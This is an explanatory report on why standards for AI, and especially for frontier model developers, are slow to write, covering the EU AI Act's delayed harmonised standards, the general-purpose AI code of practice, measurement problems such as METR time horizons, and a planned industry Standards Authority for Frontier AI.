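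For frontier developers, the practical gap between the two camps is smaller than the rhetoric suggests, because the states asking for more have mostly asked for access, training and standards for networks, not limits on what a model may do. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said in July 2026 that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. A voluntary Recommendation on testing frontier models would be easier to achieve, but a single member state can take it off the faster approval route. The US government tried to ban ITU work on AI governance, so it would presumably be willing to do this.

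## Europe's attempt to write AI standards to a legal deadline

The European Union's AI Act set dates for its rules to take effect on the assumption that Europe's standards bodies would have finished the supporting standards. The IEC, ISO and ITU have no such legal deadline and set their own timetables for AI standards, so the Act is the best available test of whether a deadline in law makes standards bodies finish on time. The European bodies missed the first deadline and had one of seven main standards ready by the second. By then the EU had postponed the rules that the standards were meant to support.

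### From the AI Act to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. These requirements are mostly goals. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An engineer can't test for "appropriate", so someone has to turn the goal into procedures, measures and limits.

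The EU leaves that work to standards bodies, as it does for toys and lifts. The European Commission starts the process by sending them a standardisation request, which specifies the legal requirements to cover. For AI, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, was set up in 2021 and drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national bodies, as in SC 42.

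The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors". They don't draft the standards, but they can point out early when a text is starting to depart from the law.

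A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and anyone can comment through them. It then normally goes to a second, formal vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard gives a "presumption of conformity" only once it has been cited.

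Until a standard is cited, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to persuade the authorities that its own way of managing quality satisfies the Act. If it follows a cited standard, the authorities must presume that it complies unless they can prove otherwise. The company can still choose another method, but it loses that presumption.

### The record in dates

| Date | Event | Deadline for the standards |
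|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission adopts its request, M/593 | April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act | April 2025 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission adopts a new request, M/613, which amends the first | August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures | Fourth quarter of 2026 (their own target) |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first main standard; the EU postpones the high-risk rules | |
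| October 2026 | The Commission cites that standard | |

The first deadline was probably unrealistic. According to a presentation on the Council of the EU's website, the Commission made its request 14 months before the EU published the Act, so JTC 21 began work while lawmakers could still change the requirements. After publication, the committee had about nine months left, whereas ISO gives an ordinary project 36 months to reach its final draft.

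The second deadline fell in the same month as the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Even if JTC 21 had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to implement the standards.

By October 2025 most of the drafts were clearly going to be late again. At their meeting of 14 to 16 October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on two shortcuts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would receive them only for information and final comments. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote.

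Under the second shortcut, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of each standard, which it is to start immediately after publication. A first edition could therefore contain errors that national bodies had already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and temporary.

The EU then postponed its own deadline through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The new date is 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, for systems in the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

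Lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason for the change, along with late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the EU wanted companies to have the standards before the requirements took effect. But the new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late a third time, the rules will apply without them unless the EU changes the law again.

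The postponement also exempts some systems for longer than 16 months. If the recruitment company puts its software on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once the company significantly changes the design. A competitor that launches an identical product a month later will have to comply from the start. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

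### One standard cited, six in draft

By early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC appear to have published only one of the seven main standards, EN 18286 on quality management. The "pr" in the other numbers marks a draft. The status of the drafts in the table comes from Nannini and colleagues, who worked from JTC 21's documents of January 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Articles of the Act | Latest recorded status |
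|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Working draft, before public enquiry (early 2026) |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Working draft, before public enquiry (early 2026) |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12 to 14 | Working draft, before public enquiry (early 2026) |
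| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy, robustness | 15 | Working draft, before public enquiry (early 2026) |
| prEN 18284 | Dataset quality | 10 | Working draft, before public enquiry (early 2026) |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Working draft, before public enquiry (early 2026) |

JTC 21 has published 18 documents in total and has 35 in development, according to a fact sheet on Luxembourg's government site Portail Qualité. But the published ones include Technical Reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

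CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that national bodies approved EN 18286 in June 2026. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation, had contributed to the text from the beginning. The tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October.

EN 18286 changes little for now, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims, "This standard changes everything". A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. That article won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The company gets no presumption that its product is accurate, robust or secure.

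Manufacturers have a further reason to want the other six. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product without an outside body if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied standards covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, or substitutes written by the Commission. EN 18286 covers Article 17, so it doesn't help meet that condition.

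EN 18286 took a little under a year to go from the start of its public enquiry to citation. About five months of that passed between the end of the enquiry and approval, and skipping the formal vote might save most of that time. On a similar schedule, a draft that began its enquiry in January 2027 could be cited by the end of that year, or as early as the summer if it skipped the vote, possibly after the first high-risk rules had begun to apply.

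Late standards can also be out of date by the time they are published. Nannini and colleagues point out that the main surveys of attacks on AI agents came out after the drafting cycle for the cybersecurity standard, and the January working documents did not yet reflect them. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a think tank, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

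### Why JTC 21 did not adopt the ISO standards

The European Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, but its FAQ explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires. Europe could have saved years by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management and ISO/IEC 23894 for risk management, both published in 2023, as an agreement between ISO and CEN allows.

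The two AI standards and the AI Act differ mainly in whose risk they address. The standards come from the tradition of corporate management. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and in practice the objectives are the organisation's own. The AI Act comes from the tradition of product safety. It defines risk in terms of harm, much as ISO and the IEC do in their own guide to writing safety standards, and it protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

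Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model wrongly rejects 2% of applicants from one ethnic group. A risk manager who follows ISO 31000 might weigh lost business, complaints and reputational damage against the cost of a better model, and accept the risk. Under the Act, the harm to the rejected applicants matters even if it costs the bank nothing.

The contrast is less sharp for ISO/IEC 42001, which also covers effects on individuals and society. But it lets the company set the limits and choose the scope, and neither freedom suits a law that applies to every high-risk system on the market.

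JTC 21's programme does include some international work, such as joint texts with ISO and the IEC on logging (prEN ISO/IEC 24970) and on evaluating language systems (prEN ISO/IEC 23282).

### A code of practice for general-purpose models

None of the seven main standards covers the models that frontier developers train. The Act regulates high-risk *systems* according to their use and has a separate chapter for general-purpose *models*. All providers of these models have some duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations).

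The Act allows for a harmonised standard on these duties too, but until one exists, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The obvious reason is that the duties applied from August 2025, and no standards committee could have met that date. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. It appeared in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May, compared with a delay of more than a year for the standards.

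The code's content is much closer to a safety standard in the strict sense than anything from ISO, the IEC or the ITU. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories with the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory must write a framework explaining how it will handle these risks, but it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it would under ISO/IEC 42001.

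Commitment 8 illustrates the code's level of detail. It requires a company to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a "healthy risk culture", which would be hard to verify, and ISO and the IEC require every requirement in a standard to be verifiable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, analyses how to interpret this one commitment and adds a checklist. A standards committee might have settled some of those questions before publication, but it would have taken much longer.

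The code also has less legal force. In the Omnibus, the European Union states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code through an implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result, and companies can rely on a code it finds adequate. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026, which makes the code's legal status more important.

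The Commission does not appear to have requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. All ten areas in its existing request concern high-risk systems. The Omnibus requires it to make another request, but for standards that help manufacturers comply with the high-risk rules and other product laws at the same time. EN 18286 took 38 months from request to publication. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took as long, the standard would appear in March 2030.

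### Explanations for the delay

CEN and CENELEC defend their pace by saying they must balance timely delivery against inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. Their October 2025 update describes JTC 21 as having the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, with members from industry, small companies, universities and civil society. Agreement among so many interests takes time, but a standard written by only a few companies would have less claim to stand in for the law.

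Some critics dispute that the process is as open as this suggests. After publishing a report on AI standardisation, one critic complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The critic had met Commission officials in January 2025 to ask about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

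The critics have a point about access. Drafts are confidential until the public enquiry, so Nannini and colleagues could discuss the clauses of only one of the seven main standards. But more openness would probably not make the work faster. The October shortcuts reduced openness by moving the drafting of six standards into a smaller group. CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, although the shortcuts mean that comments made there may have to wait for the second edition.

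The need for consensus can't explain all of the delay. The Commission can write its own guidelines without agreement among national bodies, yet it missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the draft came out on 19 May. The Commission can also write "common specifications" to replace missing standards, but lawmakers listed those as late too.

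The difficulty of standardising AI seems to be a large part of the problem. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, also relies on harmonised standards. The standards bodies accepted that request in April 2025, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first standard to 18 November 2026. That took 19 months, half as long as the first main AI standard. One standard from each programme is thin evidence, but the difference is consistent with established security practice being easier to write down than tests for AI are to invent.

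### What carries over to the IEC, ISO and ITU

The EU had more ways to apply pressure than ISO, the IEC and the ITU have. It set a date in law, funded the drafting with grants, put officials in the meetings and could threaten to write the rules itself. This still produced only one main standard in just over three years. The international bodies have only their internal time limits, and no company faces a fine if SC 42 is late. They are unlikely to work faster on a similarly difficult subject.

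But JTC 21 had a harder task than SC 42 in one respect, because its standards must match a law article by article and then pass the Commission's review, whereas SC 42 can publish whatever its national bodies accept. An international standard on the same subject could therefore come sooner, but it would be looser. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, was published two and a half years before EN 18286, but Europe could not use it.

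ISO and the IEC could easily copy the small drafting group, one of Europe's two October shortcuts. Skipping the final vote would be harder to copy. They already skip it when a draft passes without technical changes, but Europe's version allows a standard to be published with technical comments still unanswered. That might be sensible for a test of AI models, which the committee would have to revise soon anyway, but people who object to a limit on acceptable risk would have good reason to insist on an answer first.

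European deadlines may also directly speed up a few international texts. For example, ISO/IEC 23282 is one of the joint texts in JTC 21's programme, so Europe has its own reason to want it finished before December 2027. SC 42's planned specification for testing generative text systems is meant to build on ISO/IEC 23282.

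## Why standards for frontier developers are hard to write

Europe's delayed standards cover AI systems with a known use, such as ranking job applicants. Standards for the companies that train frontier models would be harder to write. Nobody has settled how to measure the risks, the models change faster than committees work, and a few companies hold much of the evidence. The United States and China would both vote on the text. Where no law or large customer requires a standard, developers have little reason to want one.

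### Immature measurement

To limit a risk, a standards committee has to know how much of it is tolerable and how to measure it. Older industries have set numerical limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, so a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year should expect at most one such failure every 20 years. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts these figures with frontier AI, where developers rarely express acceptable risk as a likelihood of harm.

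Most frontier developers use capability thresholds instead. A company might decide, for example, that a model needs stronger safeguards before release if it can plan an attack on a corporate network. But the harm also depends on who can use the model, what else an attacker needs and how well the victims defend themselves. Two models with the same capability can pose very different risks if one is open to everybody and the other only to vetted customers. A capability threshold gives neither the probability nor the severity of harm, which ISO and the IEC use to define risk.

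Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. Many assess "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline may be what people can do without AI, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline is another model, it can rise with each release, so small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be at most 10% riskier than the most dangerous model already on the market. If 12 releases in a row each use the full allowance, every company has followed the rule, but the risk is 3.1 times what it was at the start (1.1 to the power of 12).

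Safeguards are also hard to rate, because many are too new to have a track record. For example, developers can train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but attackers can often restore it. In one public competition, participants carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might be more durable. Early evidence suggests that it can work for complex subjects such as science, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

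Even capability is hard to measure at the frontier. A common measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a standard had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether this model exceeded it. Part of the difficulty is that long tasks are expensive to time. As of January 2026, METR had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

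The best reply is that researchers are learning to turn capability scores into estimates of harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that other researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers split an attack into steps, estimate the chance of success at each step without AI, and then use benchmark results to estimate how much AI raises it. With invented figures for a ransomware attack, the calculation looks like this:

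| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| An employee opens the attacker's message | 10% | 20% |
| The malware gets past the defences | 20% | 40% |
| The attacker locks the files before anyone notices | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 1% | 4% |

If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim €50,000, the expected annual damage rises from €5 million to €20 million. A committee could set a limit on expected annual damage. The least reliable step is converting a benchmark score into a figure such as 40%, which still depends heavily on expert judgement.

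Committees could also begin with the less contentious parts. Ziosi and colleagues attribute only eight of the paper's 39 open problems to a lack of scientific or technical consensus. They class 12 as poor implementation of practices that experts already broadly accept, and nearly all the rest as conflicts with established risk management. One of the 12 is how to define a serious incident consistently and link incident reports to corrective action. A committee could work on that without waiting for a better way to measure risk.

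### The pace of AI progress

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. An ISO or IEC project has 36 months to reach its final draft, and at that rate time horizons would double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. The table compares the two rates over several periods that matter to a committee. One is the five years between revisions, which *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives as typical.

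| Period | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 36 months (project to final draft) | 1,024 times | 35 times |
| 48 months (with the longest extension) | about 10,300 times | 116 times |
| 60 months (typical interval between revisions) | about 104,000 times | 380 times |

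This calculation is not a forecast. Small errors in the doubling time compound, so if the true value were 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, the 36-month figure would be about 550 or 2,200. An error of that size is plausible. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied METR's treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

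A 1,024-fold longer horizon also doesn't mean a model is 1,024 times as capable or dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

AI performance on real work may lag well behind the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated on METR's scale with horizons from internal company data, both at an 80% success rate. The METR-scale estimates were 33 times as long as the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to a lag of five doublings, or about 18 months, which is only half the length of a standards project. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so performance on real work may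 be improving considerably more slowly than the table suggests.

The practical problem for a committee is that its tests soon become too easy. METR released its original set of tasks in March 2025, and most of those used to calculate time horizons took people eight hours or less. By November, according to METR (2025), frontier models could already complete many of them, and METR was building longer ones. A committee that had adopted the March tasks would probably still have been at the working draft stage by then. Individual experts also struggle to predict the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered the forecast much too conservative.

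The usual answer is to keep the process rules, which age slowly, in the main text and put the tests in an annex with numbered versions. A smaller group can then update the annex without reopening the standard. ISO already does something similar with ISO 4217, the standard for currency codes such as USD. A maintenance agency updates the code list when a country changes its currency. If the annex were updated every six months, the tests would fall behind by a factor of about three between versions, rather than a thousand.

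However, changing a test is likely to be more contentious than adding a currency code, because a harder test could fail a product that passed the month before. The group that controls the annex would have much of the full committee's power, so governments and companies would want a say in its membership. Certificates would also have to state which version of the annex the auditor used.

### Who takes part and what they can see

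Most national bodies are general standards organisations with little deep AI expertise of their own. They depend on experts from companies, universities and government, and if most of those experts come from industry, companies can steer the result. Government AI safety institutes could offset this, but they have no seat in ISO or the IEC. An institute can only advise its country's national body or have one of its staff nominated to a working group. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, the institutes had largely stayed out of the process as of 2024.

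The experts are volunteers, and taking part mainly requires their time. Someone who gives a project one day a week for three years spends about 60% of a working year on it. There may also be travel costs, and some national bodies charge fees. A frontier developer can easily pay for all this, though it may not want to spare the engineers who understand its tests. A small company or consumer group may be unable to send anyone. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, asks governments to help with funding, tax incentives and training.

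Money won't help much if a country has few suitable people to send to standards committees. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries and finds most weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in institutions and organisation. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy frontier AI.

Experts who do take part may not be allowed to see the most useful evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had a high level of access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers. A standards committee would probably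 see less than METR did, because competitors' employees can sit in its working groups and its drafts go to dozens of countries.

Committees can work around some of the secrecy, since a standard for a test needs the procedure and not every result. They could also require companies and evaluators to be open about what they withhold. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. A committee could turn this into a requirement:

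> The evaluation report shall state whether the developer removed any information, and which conclusions depend on it.

Groups outside the formal standards bodies have begun to write standards for frontier developers. METR has contributed to two of them. STREAM covers what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

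Setting a limit is harder without the results, because a committee that doesn't know how current models score could choose a limit that every model passes or that none can meet. Government institutes with access to the models could tell the committee whether a proposed limit was sensible without revealing any company's score, but the companies and the other national bodies would have to trust the institutes.

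### Agreement between rival states

Neither the United States nor China has a veto in SC 42. If 40 votes are counted, 11 must be against a draft to defeat it, so either country would need ten allies. But a voluntary standard that one of them rejects is of little use for frontier AI, because that country's companies can ignore it.

Tests for severe risks are especially awkward to negotiate. A realistic test of cyberattack ability could show others how to attack, or how capable a country's models are. Countries also compete over trade, and ICC complains that some participants use standards projects to promote their own policy or commercial interests.

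One response is to bring fewer countries together at the start. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groupings in which the institutes could help to write standards:

| Members | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
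| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The Seoul Declaration dates from an AI summit in May 2024 and is unrelated to the standards bodies' Seoul Statement of 2025. Its original signatories are the European Union, the United States and nine US allies or partners. If this group wrote standards, it could move quickly and would find it easier to agree on how much risk to accept, but the standards would lose acceptance elsewhere, above all in China. The nearest existing equivalent to such a group is the international network of AI institutes, most of which would need a broader mandate and more staff.

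The signatories could later submit their text to SC 42, but they couldn't pass it alone. The European Union has no vote there. If a ballot had 40 counted votes, all from participating members, the ten signatory countries would need 20 others to vote with them to keep the votes against to no more than a quarter.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers and might ease dangerous competition between them. But it would leave out nearly everyone else, including most companies and civil society groups, and it would need strong political support. That support was already doubtful in 2024 because of American suspicion of China's conduct in international organisations, and it became less likely when the US government rejected international oversight in 2026.

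Experts seem closer to agreement than their governments. The head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, a professor at Renmin University and a researcher at Cambridge jointly led the World Internet Conference report. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, as well as BSI and SaferAI, a European safety group. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, against thresholds set in advance, wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for evaluations that others can compare and review. This is encouraging, but the listed contributors include no American frontier developer, and it is much harder to agree on a number for a threshold than to agree that thresholds should exist.

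Working through the whole of SC 42 gives a standard the widest acceptance and needs no new organisation, but it is slow and suits terminology and technical interfaces better than safety limits. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is an odd example for this group because NIST, the US standards institute, had listed it among the subjects that needed more basic science before they were standardised. NIST listed incident response plans and shared testing practices as ready and urgent.

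Incident response looks like the best subject for rival countries to start with. Each country benefits if the other's companies can contain a dangerous failure, and a response plan doesn't have to reveal how capable a model is. Such a standard would be worth having, but it would apply mostly after something had gone wrong.

### Weak demand

ISO and the IEC respond to their members' proposals, which are supposed to reflect a need in the market. The need for many technical standards is obvious. For example, a phone that can't play other companies' videos won't sell. But a developer that delays a model to meet a safety limit bears the whole loss, while a competitor that ignores the limit may win the customers. Both might prefer that everyone had to comply, but neither has much reason to go first.

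A proposal for a new standard needs experts from at least five participating members, and a company has little reason to assign its best people to drafting one that nobody will ask for. Lawmakers may also hesitate to rely on a standard that doesn't exist yet. Even after AI standards are published, ICC reports that many organisations have trouble adopting them because they lack awareness, technical expertise or clarity about regulation.

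Governments can create the demand through laws or their own purchasing rules, as ICC recommends. Purchasing rules are quicker because they often need no new law, and they would give developers a reason to help improve a test as well as run it.

ICC's recommendations would do less for frontier safety than this suggests. ICC wants governments to prefer industry-led international standards to national requirements, and the standards it names include ISO/IEC 42001 and the guidance on risk management and impact assessment. None of them sets a limit for a frontier model. A government that cited only those would increase demand for documents that already exist. Europe's delays have also shown that demand doesn't make standards on a hard subject easier to write.

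### The risk of standardising too early

Some of the delay could be useful. Once a standard is published, contracts, certificates, staff training and perhaps laws come to rely on it, and everyone who has paid to comply has a reason to resist changing it. If the standard contains a poor test, developers may train their models to pass it, and customers may treat passing as proof of safety.

Ziosi and colleagues give several reasons for this concern. They warn that simple risk scores can encourage "premature closure" when the same risk could lead to harm in several ways. They also warn that a convincing safety case could create false confidence in frontier AI, because important hazards may be unknown. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, and the method was designed for mature technologies.

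If a standard had prescribed METR's original tasks, auditors might still be using them, even though METR released a more precise version in January 2026, less than a year after the first. With the original tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimated time horizon. The new version reduced this to 2.3 times.

But having no standard can entrench poor practice too. Each frontier developer chooses its own thresholds and baselines, and customers and regulators are getting used to them. The longer that lasts, the harder it will be for companies to switch to a common rule. A committee can also limit the damage from an early mistake. It can publish a Technical Specification rather than a full standard, and start a revision whenever it chooses instead of waiting five years. It can also state in the text what passing does not prove.

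The objection is strongest against a single score or a performance limit, where an error could lead to a dangerous model being approved. It is much weaker against rules that require developers to keep records, report incidents and disclose how they ran their tests. Such rules may prove incomplete, but they would produce much of the evidence a committee needs to write a better limit later.

### Which obstacles a decision could remove

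The obstacles differ in how far somebody could remove them simply by deciding to. This ranking starts with the easiest:

| Obstacle | Who could act | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | One government or large buyer | Getting a usable standard written |
| Participation and secrecy | Governments, through funding and disclosure rules; developers | Evidence too sensitive to share |
| Pace | ISO and the IEC, through versioned annexes and faster revisions | New kinds of model that the standard did not anticipate |
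| Rival states | The US and Chinese governments together | Disagreement over acceptable risk |
| Immature measurement | Nobody by decision alone | Research |

Participation and secrecy rank together, but participation is much easier to fix. A government can fund experts' participation within a single budget year, whereas forcing companies to disclose test results would require a law and careful protection for dangerous information. Pace ranks above rivalry because ISO and the IEC can change how they maintain a standard without the rival governments having to trust each other, although ISO and IEC members would still have to agree to the change.

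Measurement comes last because a committee can't establish by vote how likely a model is to cause a disaster. Governments and developers can probably speed up the research by funding it and giving evaluators better access. They can also simply choose the answers to some questions, such as which baseline to use. But if a committee set a limit before anyone could measure the risk reliably, auditors could check a model against it and still not know whether the model was safe.

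## Other bodies writing rules for frontier developers

Companies and governments are working on rules for frontier developers before researchers have solved the measurement problem. Since July 2026 the leading American developers have planned their own standards authority and signed an accord with the White House, while Australia and Britain have announced plans for mandatory rules and an international compact. Some of these efforts could produce text for ISO, the IEC or the ITU to adopt. Others could address the same subjects so much sooner that a formal standard would add little, as the EU's code of practice already does for general-purpose models in Europe.

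### A self-regulator for frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a new American organisation to test the most capable AI models before companies release them. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the tests would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

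Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to set one up, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft did not win enough support within the administration. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

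So they decided to go ahead alone. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December there was no sign of a launch.

The fullest account of the plan is in Chinese. 李 (Li Jia), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a summary of The Information's reporting, lists four main tasks:

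- supporting tests by outside organisations before a company deploys a model
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- setting up a system to accredit independent auditors

The authority would also write the criteria for deciding which models need an evaluation. ISO and the IEC have published nothing comparable for frontier models. If the authority's rules set requirements and covered severe risks, they could meet the strict reading of a safety standard in every respect except who publishes them.

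Its model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from federal law, and the planned authority would have no such backing:

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | By law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public | Not settled |
| Government oversight | The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and reviews its rules | None |
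| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Not settled |

A broker that FINRA expels can't lawfully go on selling shares to the public, but an AI company that left the Standards Authority could go on releasing models unless a law, a large customer or an insurer required membership.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models, but some members doubt it has the resources for all the tests that will be needed. The group also had not decided who could join. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, although the rules could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

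Competitors object to leaving the rules to three of the largest companies. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere accepts that AI needs guardrails but disagrees about who should write them. The concern is reasonable even if the three companies mean well, because a test that costs millions of dollars would hurt a small developer far more than it would Google.

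Other critics think companies will be too lenient with themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that a regulator set the standards, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research. The regulator could never lower a standard once it was set. That would stop companies from lobbying for weaker rules, but it would also make a badly designed test hard to remove.

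The main argument for the authority is that the three companies have the models, the test results and the engineers, and don't need approval from dozens of national bodies. They could publish a test within months and replace it when newer models make it obsolete, which no ISO committee can do. But outsiders won't know whether a pass means much unless they can inspect the tests and the results.

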